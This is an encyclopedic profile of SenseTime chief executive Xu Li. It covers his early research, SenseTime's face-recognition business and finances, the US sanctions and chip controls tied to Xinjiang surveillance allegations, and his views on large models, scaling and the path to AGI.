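# SenseTime CEO Xu Li on AGI in China, US sanctions and AI governance

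## Xu Li's career and SenseTime's business, 2014 to 2026

Xu Li (徐立) is a Chinese computer scientist and the co-founder, executive chairman and chief executive of SenseTime, an artificial intelligence company listed in Hong Kong. SenseTime became known for face recognition and sold much of its software to Chinese city governments. Since 2023 it has reorganized its business around large models, the technology behind chatbots. Its stated long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can.

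Xu's views on these subjects carry weight partly because of his position. The US government has sanctioned SenseTime over allegations about surveillance in Xinjiang, which the company denies, while in China Xu is an establishment figure. He gave a New Year's speech on state television on 31 December 2025. According to SenseTime's transcript, he said the company reached more than 200 cities and four billion devices, and that half of China's roughly 300 prefecture-level cities ran its software. These are the company's own figures, but they explain why Xu speaks about AI regulation as a supplier to the state and about AGI as a seller of AI products.

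### From image processing to face recognition

Xu earned a bachelor's degree in 2004 and a master's in 2007 from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, then a doctorate in 2010 from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where he worked on computer vision and computational imaging. He stayed at CUHK as a postdoctoral fellow until 2013, then worked as a research scientist at the computer maker Lenovo. The degree dates come from *Directors and Senior Management*, a chapter of SenseTime's 2021 listing prospectus.

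His best-known research is an algorithm from 2011 called L0 smoothing, which strips fine texture out of a photograph and leaves the main outlines sharp. Given an original image I, it searches for a new image S that makes this total as small as possible:

(sum over all pixels of (S − I)²) + λ × (number of pixels where S differs from its neighbours)

The first term keeps the new image close to the old one. The second counts changes in brightness or colour regardless of their size ("L0" is the mathematical name for this count). A large jump adds no more to the count than a tiny one, so the way to lower the count while changing the image least is to flatten thousands of tiny jumps, such as grain or faint shading, and keep the few large ones. With a higher λ, the picture looks something like a cartoon, with flat patches and crisp borders. An ordinary blur averages neighbouring pixels, which smears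 the outlines along with the texture.

This was hand-designed mathematics that used no training data, whereas the work that led to SenseTime used deep learning, in which a neural network learns a task from examples. Tang Xiao'ou, a CUHK professor with a doctorate from MIT, set up the university's Multimedia Laboratory in 2001, and it became an early centre of deep learning. In 2014 his team built a face recognition algorithm called DeepID. The South China Morning Post reported that it could tell faces apart with 99.15% accuracy, ahead of Facebook's DeepFace. CUHK credits Tang and his team with founding SenseTime the same year.

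SenseTime dates its incorporation to 15 October 2014. It calls Xu a co-founder, although he did not leave Lenovo to join until March 2015. He has run its business side ever since. Tang designed the research strategy, his brother-in-law Wang Xiaogang became chief scientist, and Xu Bing, a doctoral student from the laboratory, handled fundraising.

### How perception AI made money

Xu calls this first generation of products perception AI. These systems recognise faces, objects and scenes. To build one, engineers train a network on images that people have labelled ("this is the same person", "this is a traffic accident") until its answers match the labels, then install it in a phone, a camera or a customer's server. A network trained to match faces cannot detect smoke, so a customer with twenty problems needs about twenty models.

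According to the *Summary* of SenseTime's prospectus, the company's stock of commercial AI models grew from 2,994 at the end of 2018 to 22,196 by June 2021. Yearly output per research employee rose from 0.44 models in 2019 to a yearly rate of 5.24 in the first half of 2021. The city platform held more than 14,000 models for tasks such as detecting incidents and checking the condition of public facilities. Other models went to shops, factories, carmakers, and phone brands that wanted face unlocking or photo effects. SenseTime based its prices mainly on the number and complexity of the models, the hardware needed to run them, the number of devices and the installation work.

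The weakness of this business model is that every new use requires new data collection, new training and often new hardware on site. SenseTime therefore cannot increase revenue at little extra cost, as a firm selling copies of one program can. It responded by making each AI model cheaper to produce.

### The 2018 boom and its critics

In April 2018 SenseTime announced a US$600 million round led by the e-commerce group Alibaba. A Bloomberg report published by Fortune as *This Chinese Facial Recognition Surveillance Company Is Now the World’s Most Valuable* (2018) called it the world's most valuable AI startup, at more than US$3 billion. Seven weeks later SenseTime raised another US$620 million at a valuation of over US$4.5 billion. Fortune's *The World’s Biggest AI Startup Raises $1.2 Billion in Mere Months* (2018) reported that some investors were by then warning of a downturn if Chinese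 AI companies failed to increase their revenue. In September SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to provide all of a US$654 million round at a valuation of US$6.3 billion.

The share register in SenseTime's *History and Corporate Structure* complicates the April headline, because it shows that Alibaba bought part of its stake at a valuation of only US$1.8 billion, under an agreement signed on 3 April, and the rest at US$3.2 billion. "Most valuable" referred to the price of the latest private share sale, which had little to do with sales or profits.

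Chinese media came to call SenseTime and three rivals, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, the "four AI dragons". All four sold face recognition, with public security and city management among their main markets. Xu told Bloomberg in April 2018 that SenseTime's edge over its rivals was its ability to handle many datasets and products at once: "What is difficult is if you're dealing with different video streams in different formats." The new money would pay for at least five supercomputers and a service code-named Viper, which was eventually meant to process 100,000 live camera feeds simultaneously. Police forces bought this kind of system and were also an important source of training images.

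Several claims from that interview can now be set against audited accounts.

- Xu projected revenue of several billion yuan for 2018. The company took in RMB 1.85 billion.
- He gave average growth over the previous three years as 400%. Growth was 63% in 2019 and 14% in 2020.
- SenseTime claimed to work with 40 city authorities. The prospectus counts 21 cities served at the end of 2018, though the two figures may rest on different definitions.
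- Bloomberg reported that the company had turned profitable in 2017. It made a loss in 2018, even on its own adjusted measure.

When SenseTime listed, critics complained that it depended on government projects and that it lost money. The first complaint is well supported. "Smart City" sales, whose end users were mainly municipal governments and their departments, rose from 28.6% of revenue in 2018 to 47.6% in the first half of 2021. The Standard's *Testing time for SenseTime IPO* pointed to this dependence and to research spending that had risen above revenue.

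The Bamboo Works' *Long-Time Money-Losing AI Giant SenseTime Seeks High Valuation Listing* reports losses of more than RMB 24 billion between 2018 and mid-2021. About RMB 19 billion of that was an accounting effect. SenseTime's accounts treated its investors' preferred shares as debt, so whenever the company's valuation rose, the debt grew and the increase was recorded as a loss. SenseTime still had operating losses of RMB 5.9 billion over the period, and its operations used RMB 5.7 billion in cash.

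### How much of SenseTime the state owns

Many accounts describe SenseTime as partly state-owned and say that the China Internet Investment Fund, a vehicle of the country's internet regulator, holds a "golden share" in it, a small stake with outsized powers. A unit of the same fund bought 1% of the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and a government official joined that subsidiary's board, as described in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary*. The legal scholar Angela Zhang observed in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that such stakes at ByteDance and Sina also brought veto rights over important corporate decisions.

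The evidence for SenseTime is weaker. The fund held 271.74 million shares of the parent company, 0.86% before the listing and 0.82% after it. At the price of that 2018 round, the shares cost about US$50 million, and they were of the same class that Alibaba and the American firm Silver Lake bought. According to the prospectus, the special rights of all pre-listing investors would end on listing, and none of the eight directors' biographies mentions the fund. This supports calling the fund a small shareholder but does not establish special powers over the listed company. However, the parent's share register would not show a separate arrangement at a mainland subsidiary, such as the one at ByteDance.

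Among other state bodies, a national fund for restructuring state enterprises held 1.39% and two Shanghai state companies together held 1.33%, compared with 14.88% for SoftBank and 7.59% for Alibaba. In those years the state had more influence over SenseTime as a customer and patron than as a shareholder. In 2018 it also designated the company China's national platform for "intelligent vision".

### Tang's death and the turn to large models

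Xu was already both chairman and chief executive by the time of the listing, so SenseTime's top leadership did not change when Tang died on 15 December 2023, aged 55. The shares still fell sharply. SenseTime had grown out of Tang's laboratory, and he died while the company was changing its business. Xu has since led it with a board that includes Wang Xiaogang and Lin Dahua, another co-founder from the research side.

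The change had begun in 2022, when revenue fell 19% and the number of commercial customers in the "Smart Business" division dropped from 922 to 717. In its results statement for that year, SenseTime said that AGI had "made significant progress driven by large computing power and large models". It was using the term loosely, since no system in 2022 could do most of what a person can. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean human-level AI, but companies often apply it to any general-purpose system. This ambiguity matters whenever Xu or SenseTime describes AGI as under way.

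A **large model** is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, images or other data and usable for many tasks. The weak point of SenseTime's old business was that it needed hundreds of models for jobs that one large model can take over. A **token** is the small unit, often a word or part of one, in which such a model reads and produces data. Sellers usually charge by the token, so token counts are a rough measure of use. **Compute** is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models. SenseTime had 1.2 exaFLOPS in mid-2021 (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second) and reported operating 48 by August 2026, although companies do not always count such figures at the same numerical precision.

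SenseTime launched SenseNova, its family of large models, in April 2023. Generative AI, which produces text, images or video, soon outsold everything else the company offered. This category includes computing services for other companies as well as SenseTime's own models and applications.

SenseTime then reorganised under a plan called "1+X". The "1" is its core business of generative AI and computer vision, and the "X" is a set of other businesses, including smart cars and healthcare, that it has restructured to operate more independently. On the technology site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) attributed SenseTime's better results in early 2025 partly to the plan. In August 2025, SenseTime stopped including the autonomous driving unit in its consolidated accounts.

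### Revenue and losses, year by year

The yearly figures below come from SenseTime's *Annual Report 2022* and *Annual Report 2025*. The 2026 figures come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* and a later business update. The generative AI shares for 2024 and 2025 come from KrASIA's *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth*.

| Period | Revenue (RMB bn) | Gross margin | Profit or loss (RMB bn) | Generative AI share of revenue |
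| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 1.85 | 56.5% | −3.43 | – |
| 2019 | 3.03 | 56.8% | −4.97 | – |
| 2020 | 3.45 | 70.6% | −12.16 | – |
| 2021 | 4.70 | 69.7% | −17.18 | – |
| 2022 | 3.81 | 66.8% | −6.09 | – |
| 2023 | 3.41 | 44.1% | −6.49 | about 21% (first half) |
| 2024 | 3.77 | 42.9% | −4.31 | 63.7% |
| 2025 | 5.01 | 41.0% | −1.78 | 72.4% |
| First half 2026 | 2.91 | 41.4% | +0.62 | 79.9% |
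| First nine months 2026 | 3.79 | 43.4% | not published | not published |

The Standard's *SenseTime still in the red by 24b yuan* puts generative AI at 60.4% of revenue in 2024. The 2023 share is an estimate calculated from the growth rates in that article. Computer vision, once nearly all of SenseTime's business, made up 17% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

The loss in the profit column shrank by almost two thirds between 2021 and 2022 only because the preferred shares had turned into ordinary ones at the listing. The adjusted loss, which leaves such items out, more than tripled, from RMB 1.42 billion to RMB 4.74 billion. By 2025 it was down to RMB 1.96 billion, and the second half of that year was the first time since the listing that operations brought in more cash than they used.

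SenseTime's revenue is now above its 2021 peak, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, is much lower. The margin was about 70% in the last years of perception AI and has stayed between 41% and 45% since 2023. KrASIA attributed the further fall in 2025 to the infrastructure that generative AI needs.

SenseTime made a profit of RMB 617 million in the first half of 2026, its first since listing. The company attributed the profit to better trading and a large rise in the value of its holdings in other AI companies, including ones it had incubated under "1+X". The Standard's *Chinas SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026) said more directly that a rally in AI-related assets had helped cover operating losses. The adjusted figure supports this, as it was still a loss of RMB 386 million, though two thirds smaller than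 a year before. Changes in share valuations, which had exaggerated SenseTime's earlier losses, made its 2026 result look better than the underlying business.

Sales growth has since sped up. In its 18 November business update, SenseTime (2026) reported revenue of RMB 3.79 billion for the first nine months of the year, up 30.4%, with a gross margin of 43.4%. Subtracting the first half leaves about RMB 0.88 billion for the third quarter, about 60% more than a year earlier. Daily token volume on its cloud platform rose from 2.4 trillion in July to 6 trillion in October. The update gave no profit or loss figure, so the first-half result remains the latest.

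## US sanctions and chip controls, 2019 to 2026

The US government first sanctioned SenseTime in October 2019, and the company was under American restrictions when it went public and rebuilt itself around large models. The first sanctions grew out of its work in Xinjiang, a region in western China. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, the authorities there have detained more than one million Uyghurs and members of other mainly Muslim minorities. The Chinese government denies committing abuses in the region.

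### The Xinjiang allegations and SenseTime's answers

SenseTime entered Xinjiang's security market in November 2017 through a "smart policing" joint venture with Leon, one of the region's main surveillance technology companies. The Financial Times reported in April 2019 that SenseTime had sold its stake in the venture. The same month, the New York Times reported that SenseTime had supplied face recognition software to Chinese authorities, who used it to monitor Uyghurs. SenseTime told the newspaper it did not know of anyone using its technology to profile Uyghurs.

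When Washington acted in October 2019, SenseTime went further, saying it was "deeply disappointed", had no business in Xinjiang and was unaware of its technology being used there, as NBC Washington later recounted. This is hard to reconcile with the company's 2021 listing prospectus, which acknowledged earlier sales to customers in Xinjiang, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions*. Over the previous four years those sales were highest in 2019, the year of the denial, and they had stopped by the first half of 2021. Both statements could be literally true if the 2019 sales had ended by October, but the first left out a good deal about the company's business in Xinjiang.

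SenseTime added in its prospectus that the sales complied with Chinese law. The American complaint concerns the Chinese authorities' own actions, so compliance with Chinese law does not answer it.

In December 2021 the U.S. Department of the Treasury said that SenseTime's wholly owned subsidiary, Shenzhen Sensetime, had developed face recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. The most specific evidence is in the subsidiary's patent applications, which highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. SenseTime's *Company Statement* (2021) called the accusations "unfounded" and said they reflected "a fundamental misperception of our Company". It cited the company's ethics council and compliance with local laws but did not mention the patent applications.

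A patent application shows what a company says its technology can do, but does not prove that the police used it. In its release, the Treasury also describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which Xinjiang police use to track Uyghurs and flag people as potential threats, but does not say that SenseTime supplied it. There is strong public evidence that SenseTime sought police business in Xinjiang, sold to customers there and worked on recognising Uyghurs. The claim that police used its software against Uyghurs rests mainly on the New York Times report.

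### The Entity List and the Beijing subsidiary

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List. Twenty were police bodies and a police college in Xinjiang, and eight were companies, including SenseTime, its rivals Megvii and Yitu, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) accused the companies of "enabling" repression and high-technology surveillance. The legal test for listing was "reasonable cause to believe", and the notice set out no separate evidence against each company.

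Under the Entity List rules, anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, even if the seller is outside the United States. The US Commerce Department said it would presume refusal for almost everything destined for SenseTime, but would review a few categories, such as protection against chemical agents, case by case. The listing did not stop Americans from buying SenseTime's products or investing in it.

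In June 2020 the department changed the main name on the entry to Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd. SenseTime's American law firm, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, concluded that the restrictions applied only to that Beijing subsidiary. Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* noted that this was narrower than people had generally understood. The name change had looked like a clerical correction, since the address stayed the same and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) kept "Sense Time" as an alias.

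The alias leaves some room for argument because "SenseTime" is the everyday name of the whole group, but the Commerce Department does not seem to have contested the narrow reading. When Axios asked about it (*Scoop*, 2021), a department spokesperson referred to "Beijing SenseTime's placement on the Entity List" and said officials kept reviewing whether to add other parties.

Axios, using findings from the surveillance news outlet IPVM, described the arrangement as a way to sidestep the sanctions. The Beijing subsidiary owned 68 of the 100 patents SenseTime called material to its business. The copyright notice on the company's website named Beijing SenseTime in July 2021 but Shanghai SenseTime by 20 August, the day SenseTime filed its draft prospectus. This suggests the group was putting forward a company that was not under sanctions in place of the one that was. The article documents no purchase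 of American goods by the Shanghai company, and such a purchase would have been lawful if the law firm was right. SenseTime said it had introduced export compliance measures across the group.

SenseTime told prospective investors that the listing had caused no material harm to its business, but warned that if the subsidiary stayed on the list for long, it might be unable to compete in certain lines of business. *Banned, But Not Broken* (Hawkins, 2020), an outside account, supports the first statement, finding that the listing had less effect than expected. The article appeared on 31 May 2020, five days before the entry's wording was narrowed, so that change cannot fully explain why SenseTime coped.

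### The Hong Kong listing, December 2021

The second US measure came during SenseTime's share sale. The company had published its prospectus on 7 December 2021, planned to set the price on 10 December and hoped to start trading a week later. On 10 December the Treasury added SenseTime Group Limited to the NS-CMIC List, its list of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies". US persons may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of a company on this list, or products that track them. The ban was due to take effect on 8 February 2022, and investors who already held such securities had a year from the date the company was added to the list to sell them.

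The Treasury listed SenseTime because it owned or controlled Shenzhen Sensetime, a business in China's surveillance technology sector. Despite the list's name, the Treasury did not accuse SenseTime of supplying weapons, because the order behind the list also covers companies that own or control surveillance technology businesses.

SenseTime did not set a price that day, and on 13 December it postponed the offering and promised to refund applicants in full. In the notice, which Xu signed as chairman and chief executive, the company said it "remains committed to completing the Global Offering and the Listing soon" but gave no opinion on the accusations. SenseTime had rejected them in its unsigned statement two days earlier. Its language had hardened since 2019, from "deeply disappointed" to "strongly oppose", and the company now described itself as "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension".

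A week later the sale reopened on the strength of a legal argument, which SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus* sets out:

1. The Treasury had named SenseTime Group Limited. The company selling shares was its parent, SenseTime Group Inc., registered in the Cayman Islands.
2. According to the Treasury's published guidance, a listing applies only to the legal entity it names and does not extend automatically to a parent or subsidiary.
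3. SenseTime Group Limited was wholly owned by the parent and had no publicly traded securities.
4. The parent's shares could not count as a product tracking the subsidiary's securities, because the subsidiary had none.

On this reading, the Treasury's ban applied only to a subsidiary with no publicly traded shares, and Americans could still buy shares in the parent company. SenseTime excluded US investors from the offering anyway, citing the "dynamic and evolving nature" of American rules. It also warned that the Treasury might later extend the ban to the parent.

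The relaunched offer was for 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99, worth up to US$767 million. Cornerstone investors, which commit to buying a set amount before a sale opens, had agreed to take US$511.6 million, about two thirds of the total. Some of the original cornerstone investors and two of the underwriters had dropped out. Fortune (2021) listed among the investors Shanghai Guosheng Group, a Shanghai AI fund, the state-owned carmaker SAIC and a venture fund of Hong Kong's Science Park, several of which are state-linked.

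Trading began on 30 December, and SenseTime marked it with ceremonies in Shanghai and Hong Kong (SenseTime, 2021). The sanction had delayed trading by 13 days and deprived the offering of American buyers. The offering had already shrunk from an expected US$2 billion during Beijing's crackdown on technology companies, which probably reduced the sum raised more than the sanction did.

The Treasury later supported the legal argument. In January 2023 the index company FTSE Russell, citing a letter from the department, said that US sanctions did not currently prohibit American investors from holding SenseTime's shares. IPVM's *SenseTime Stock Jumps After Confirmation Not Currently Subject to US Sanctions* (2023) called this a loophole and reported that the shares rose by as much as 21% in a day. The Treasury could have closed the loophole by adding the parent company's name to the sanctions list,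 but had not done so at that point.

### The Pentagon's list

The third list, the US Defense Department's 1260H list of "Chinese military companies", did name the parent. The list is named after a section of a 2021 defence law. The official notice adding "SenseTime Group, Inc." and removing Megvii is dated 2 January 2025 and appeared on 7 January (Federal Register, 2025), though some accounts date SenseTime's designation to December 2024.

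The 1260H list has comparatively mild consequences. Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Updated List* (2025) describes it as mainly an exercise in "name and shame". The list affects sales to the Pentagon, Pentagon funding for basic research and contracts with lobbying firms, and the law firm expected Congress to add restrictions later. TechNode's *US Defense Department adds Tencent, CATL, SenseTime, and CloudWalk to military list* (2025) reported that the affected companies disputed their inclusion. SenseTime had already said in its 2021 supplemental prospectus that its products were for civilian and commercial use, not for any military application.

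The 2025 notice gave no reasons. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published on 10 June, kept SenseTime on the list and gave two. It describes the company as indirectly affiliated with SASAC, the commission that oversees state-owned enterprises, and as contributing to the defence industry because of an affiliation with the industry ministry. The notice gives no detail of either affiliation and uses the same grounds for Alibaba and Baidu. It claims that Hikvision and Yitu have links to the Chinese military but makes no such claim about SenseTime, and it does not mention Xinjiang. The public case that SenseTime is a military company is therefore much weaker than the case about surveillance.

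| List | Name on SenseTime's entry | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Last confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List, October 2019 | Beijing Sensetime Technology Development (since June 2020) | Supply of US-controlled goods, software and technology without a licence | Sellers in any country | September 2021 |
| NS-CMIC List, December 2021 | SenseTime Group Limited, a Hong Kong subsidiary | Trade in the named company's public securities | US persons | January 2023 |
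| 1260H list, January 2025 | SenseTime Group, Inc. | Some Pentagon purchases, research funding and lobbying contracts | The Pentagon and those who deal with it | June 2026 |

### Chip controls and the move to Chinese hardware

Unlike the lists, which name specific companies, the chip controls that the Commerce Department introduced in October 2022 restrict advanced AI chips by technical performance and apply to buyers throughout China. SenseTime's argument about which subsidiary the Entity List names does not exempt it from these controls, because a Shanghai sister company faces the same limits as the Beijing one. The US government has revised the limits several times since then.

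SenseTime already had a large computing network before the US sanctions. Gregory C. Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at 15,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, in 12 clusters. Given that timing, the figure reflects SenseTime's ordinary growth and is not evidence of stockpiling. The US cannot use export rules to take back chips that a company has already installed, although newer models soon outperform them.

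By October 2024 SenseTime was shifting towards Chinese chips, according to Alvin Zou, a vice president for its Asia Pacific operations. He told Nikkei Asia that the company's Shanghai data centre used hardware from Huawei and Biren Technology. His remarks do not establish what share of the computing ran on Chinese chips.

SenseTime plans to build its next computing centre in Hong Kong. On 16 June 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Hong Kong Science and Technology Parks Corporation, whose venture fund had backed the 2021 share sale. The centre would use several clusters of Chinese GPUs and provide more than 40 exaFLOPS of computing power by 2030. Two months after signing, SenseTime reported 48 exaFLOPS for all its operations, though the two figures may not use the same numerical precision. The headline of Gasgoo's *Construction Launches on Hong Kong's Largest Domestic Intelligent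 Computing Center* (2026) implies that building had begun, but the article describes an agreement, with a first stage due by the end of 2026.

SenseTime completed a cluster of about 10,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. It says the cluster combines different kinds of chips and raised total token throughput to about five times the previous level. The company did not name the manufacturers or say how many of the chips were Chinese.

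The cluster is for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. Mixed hardware handles inference more easily than training because an operator can send different customers' requests to different types of chip, which need not work in step. When a company trains a large model across thousands of chips, the chips must exchange results constantly, so slow chips or poor connections between different makes can hold up the rest. A big inference cluster therefore shows that SenseTime can serve many users with the chips it can get, but it is much weaker evidence that the company can train a leading model on them.

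### Did the restrictions fail?

Whether the measures worked depends on what each was for. The Entity List was meant to keep American technology out of the repression in Xinjiang, and by SenseTime's account its sales there had ended by early 2021. The sanction may have contributed, but SenseTime had sold its stake in the policing venture before it was put on the list, and it had other reasons to leave because it was preparing to sell shares abroad. The NS-CMIC listing, which was supposed to keep American money out of SenseTime, is a clearer failure because the Treasury named a company whose shares nobody could buy.

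The evidence on the effect of the chip controls is mixed. SenseTime's reported computing power grew about fortyfold between mid-2021 and August 2026, so the controls did not stop it from expanding. But it might have grown faster, or more cheaply, with free access to the best American chips.

SenseTime's gross margin has fallen since 2021, but its move to generative AI would probably have lowered margins even without the controls. The company also rents out computing power, so a chip shortage in China may have raised the value of the hardware it already owned. SenseTime has probably adapted to the controls at some cost, though its published figures do not separate that cost from the cost of changing its business.

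## Xu Li on large models and the path to AGI, 2023 to 2026

SenseTime launched SenseNova in Shanghai on 10 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Xu demonstrated its chatbot, SenseChat, on stage, and Reuters reported that it told a story about a cat catching fish over several rounds of questions. The public could not use SenseChat until August, after regulators had cleared it, so until then outsiders had little to compare with ChatGPT.

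InternLM followed in June. SenseTime built it with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and three universities. In their technical report, the developers described a model with 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. They reported that it beat ChatGPT on several exam-style tests, including Chinese college entrance questions, but trailed GPT-4. Because this was a joint project, its results are only limited evidence of what SenseTime could do alone.

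### Scaling laws and the comparisons with GPT

Xu's case for building ever larger models rested on scaling laws. A well-known version, published by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, predicts a language model's error like this:

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B and E are constants. E is the error that scaling cannot remove. Doubling the data shrinks the last term by only about 18%, so each improvement takes more data than the one before. If the data runs out, that term stops shrinking, however many chips a company buys.

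When SenseTime launched SenseNova 5.0 in April 2024, Xu said the company would keep following the scaling law and described knowledge, reasoning and execution as three layers of ability. SenseTime rents out computing power, so it gains when customers believe that more compute makes better models. The scaling law is well documented, but it concerns errors in predicting text and does not establish that a larger model will reach AGI.

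SenseTime measured each new version against a recent GPT model.

| Version | Compared with | Basis of SenseTime's claim | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SenseNova 5.0, April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language test: 80.03 against 79.13 |
| SenseNova 5.5, July 2024 | GPT-4o | Several core measures and live voice and video interaction | None found for the overall claim |
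| SenseNova V6, April 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Text and multimodal tests selected by SenseTime | None found for the overall claim |

The first claim has the best support, though the lead was under one point and only in Chinese. OpenAI released GPT-4o three weeks after the 5.0 launch, so any parity with its best model was brief.

SenseTime's current claims are narrower, and none amounts to saying that it has the best general model. In its November 2026 update, it placed SenseNova 6.8 Flash among the leading "Flash-class" models, meaning fast and cheap ones, and said it could carry out tasks of several hundred steps. Another model, Loop 9B, is supposed to match one three times its size. The company's strongest result is in images, where SenseNova U1 Pro, which corrects its own drafts and produces 8K pictures, ranked behind only OpenAI's GPT Image 2 series on the DesignArena leaderboard. Introducing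 U1 Pro in July 2026, Xu said multimodal AI had moved from making attractive single images to controllable generation and now to "system-level delivery", according to 证券时报's *商汤科技董事长兼CEO徐立：好的AI产品既扩展人的能力 更促进成长*. He meant that the model plans, checks and corrects a whole job.

### The price war, DeepSeek and the gap with the US

In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a capable model at about one yuan per million input tokens. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu then cut their prices steeply or gave some models away. SenseTime joined the price war that July by offering new business customers 50 million free tokens, just as OpenAI was closing its service to users in China. A search found no statement by Xu on the price war, on DeepSeek or on the size of the gap with American companies. SenseTime has also released several open models that anyone can download.

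ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates a January meeting in Beijing where other Chinese developers discussed the gap with the US. Tang Jie, founder of the model company Zhipu, said the gap might still be widening, because China's successes were in open models while most of the best American models were closed. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put American compute at ten to a hundred times China's and said serving customers used most of his team's. SenseTime may face the same trade-off, because its newest large cluster is for running models, not training them.

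### Where intelligence comes from

Xu gave his fullest account of the path to more general AI in a keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2025. *A Decade of AI Evolution* (Xu, 2025) divided the history of AI by what machines learn from. Perception AI learned from labels that people attached to images. Generative AI learned from text, which already contains human knowledge and needs no labelling. Xu predicted that the next stage would learn from interaction with the physical world.

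To show how much richer text is than labels, Xu estimated that one person would need about 10 years to label the 14 million images in ImageNet, the dataset behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. He estimated that the same person would need about 100,000 years to write the 750 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. The increase is given as thousandfold in the English transcript, but these figures make it 10,000-fold.

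The labelling estimate is reasonable. It means labelling about 3,800 images a day, or one every 7.5 seconds for eight hours, with no days off. However, the contest that made the breakthrough famous used only about 1.2 million of the images, which would take less than a year to label at that pace.

The GPT-3 figure is too high. Tom Brown and colleagues reported in their 2020 paper that they trained the model on 300 billion tokens, drawn from collections totalling about 499 billion. Writing 300 billion tokens would take 40,000 years at Xu's speed, but that speed is around 15,000 English words a day, which few people could keep up. At 2,000 words a day it would take roughly 300,000 years, so a ratio of ten thousand or more is believable.

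Counting information instead of working time gives a similar answer, so Xu's point about text holds despite the errors in the numbers. ImageNet has about 22,000 categories, so each label carries at most 14.4 bits, and all 14 million labels carry at most about 25 megabytes. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so GPT-3's training text carries about 150 gigabytes, or 6,000 times as much.

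Xu then forecast that natural language data would run out by 2027 or 2028. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Xu's forecast is close to the middle of that range. His colleague Wang Xiaogang went further that month, saying that the value of internet data "has largely been exhausted" (Zhang, 2025, *Cars Will Fuel AI’s Leap to Robots Once Internet Data ‘Drained Dry’*). Running out of new text would remove one source of improvement, but models could still improve in other ways.

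Xu's nearer-term answer is to train on text and images together, with long worked examples that reason about both. He said this had also improved SenseTime's models at text-only reasoning, but gave no figures. Lin Dahua went further in GMT8Press' *Interview with Lin Dahua, co-founder of SenseTime* (2025), calling multimodality "the only way to AGI". There is some evidence that the approach helps with spatial problems, but it is much weaker evidence that the approach leads to AGI. SenseTime reported that its small open model SenseNova-SI averaged 60.0 across five spatial tests, against 52.1 for GPT-5 and 56.2 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and published the code so that others could repeat the comparison.

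### The kittens and the world model

Xu cited the 1963 "kitten carousel" experiment to support the step to physical interaction. As he described it in the keynote, one cat moved freely while another was immobilised and saw the same things, and the cat that moved learned much faster.

Richard Held and Alan Hein, who ran the experiment, reported a more specific result. They raised most of their kittens in the dark for the first weeks, then put them in pairs in a striped cylinder for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a circle in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola, where it could move its head and legs but not walk. The walking kittens learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop. The kittens in the gondola did not, but they recovered within about two days of moving around freely in the light.

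The experiment shows that kittens need to link their own movements with what they see to guide their bodies. It did not measure general intelligence, and the kittens' quick recovery suggests that their lack of coordination was easy to fix. The experiment is therefore better evidence for Xu's claims about robots than for his claims about AGI.

Physical practice is slow and can be dangerous, so Xu proposed doing much of it inside a world model. SenseTime's version, KaiWu, began as a tool for autonomous driving. The company launched it in November 2024 and opened it as a public platform at WAIC the following July. A user describes a scene, such as another car cutting in at night in the rain, and KaiWu generates the video that seven cameras around the vehicle would record. Wang said the input can also be a vehicle's path in three dimensions.

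The hard part is making the seven videos agree. The standard method is to describe the scene once in three dimensions and work out where each object should appear in each camera. For a point X, the position in camera i is:

position in image i = Kᵢ(RᵢX + tᵢ), divided by the point's depth

Rᵢ and tᵢ describe which way the camera points and where it is mounted, and Kᵢ describes its lens. A car leaving the left edge of one view then enters the next at the correct place and size. The generator uses these positions to guide how it fills in the pixels, and it compares neighbouring views and earlier frames to keep details such as a number plate the same. SenseTime has not disclosed KaiWu's full design, but Wang's description fits this method. In one demonstration, Xu showed the scene responding to steering, brakes and throttle.

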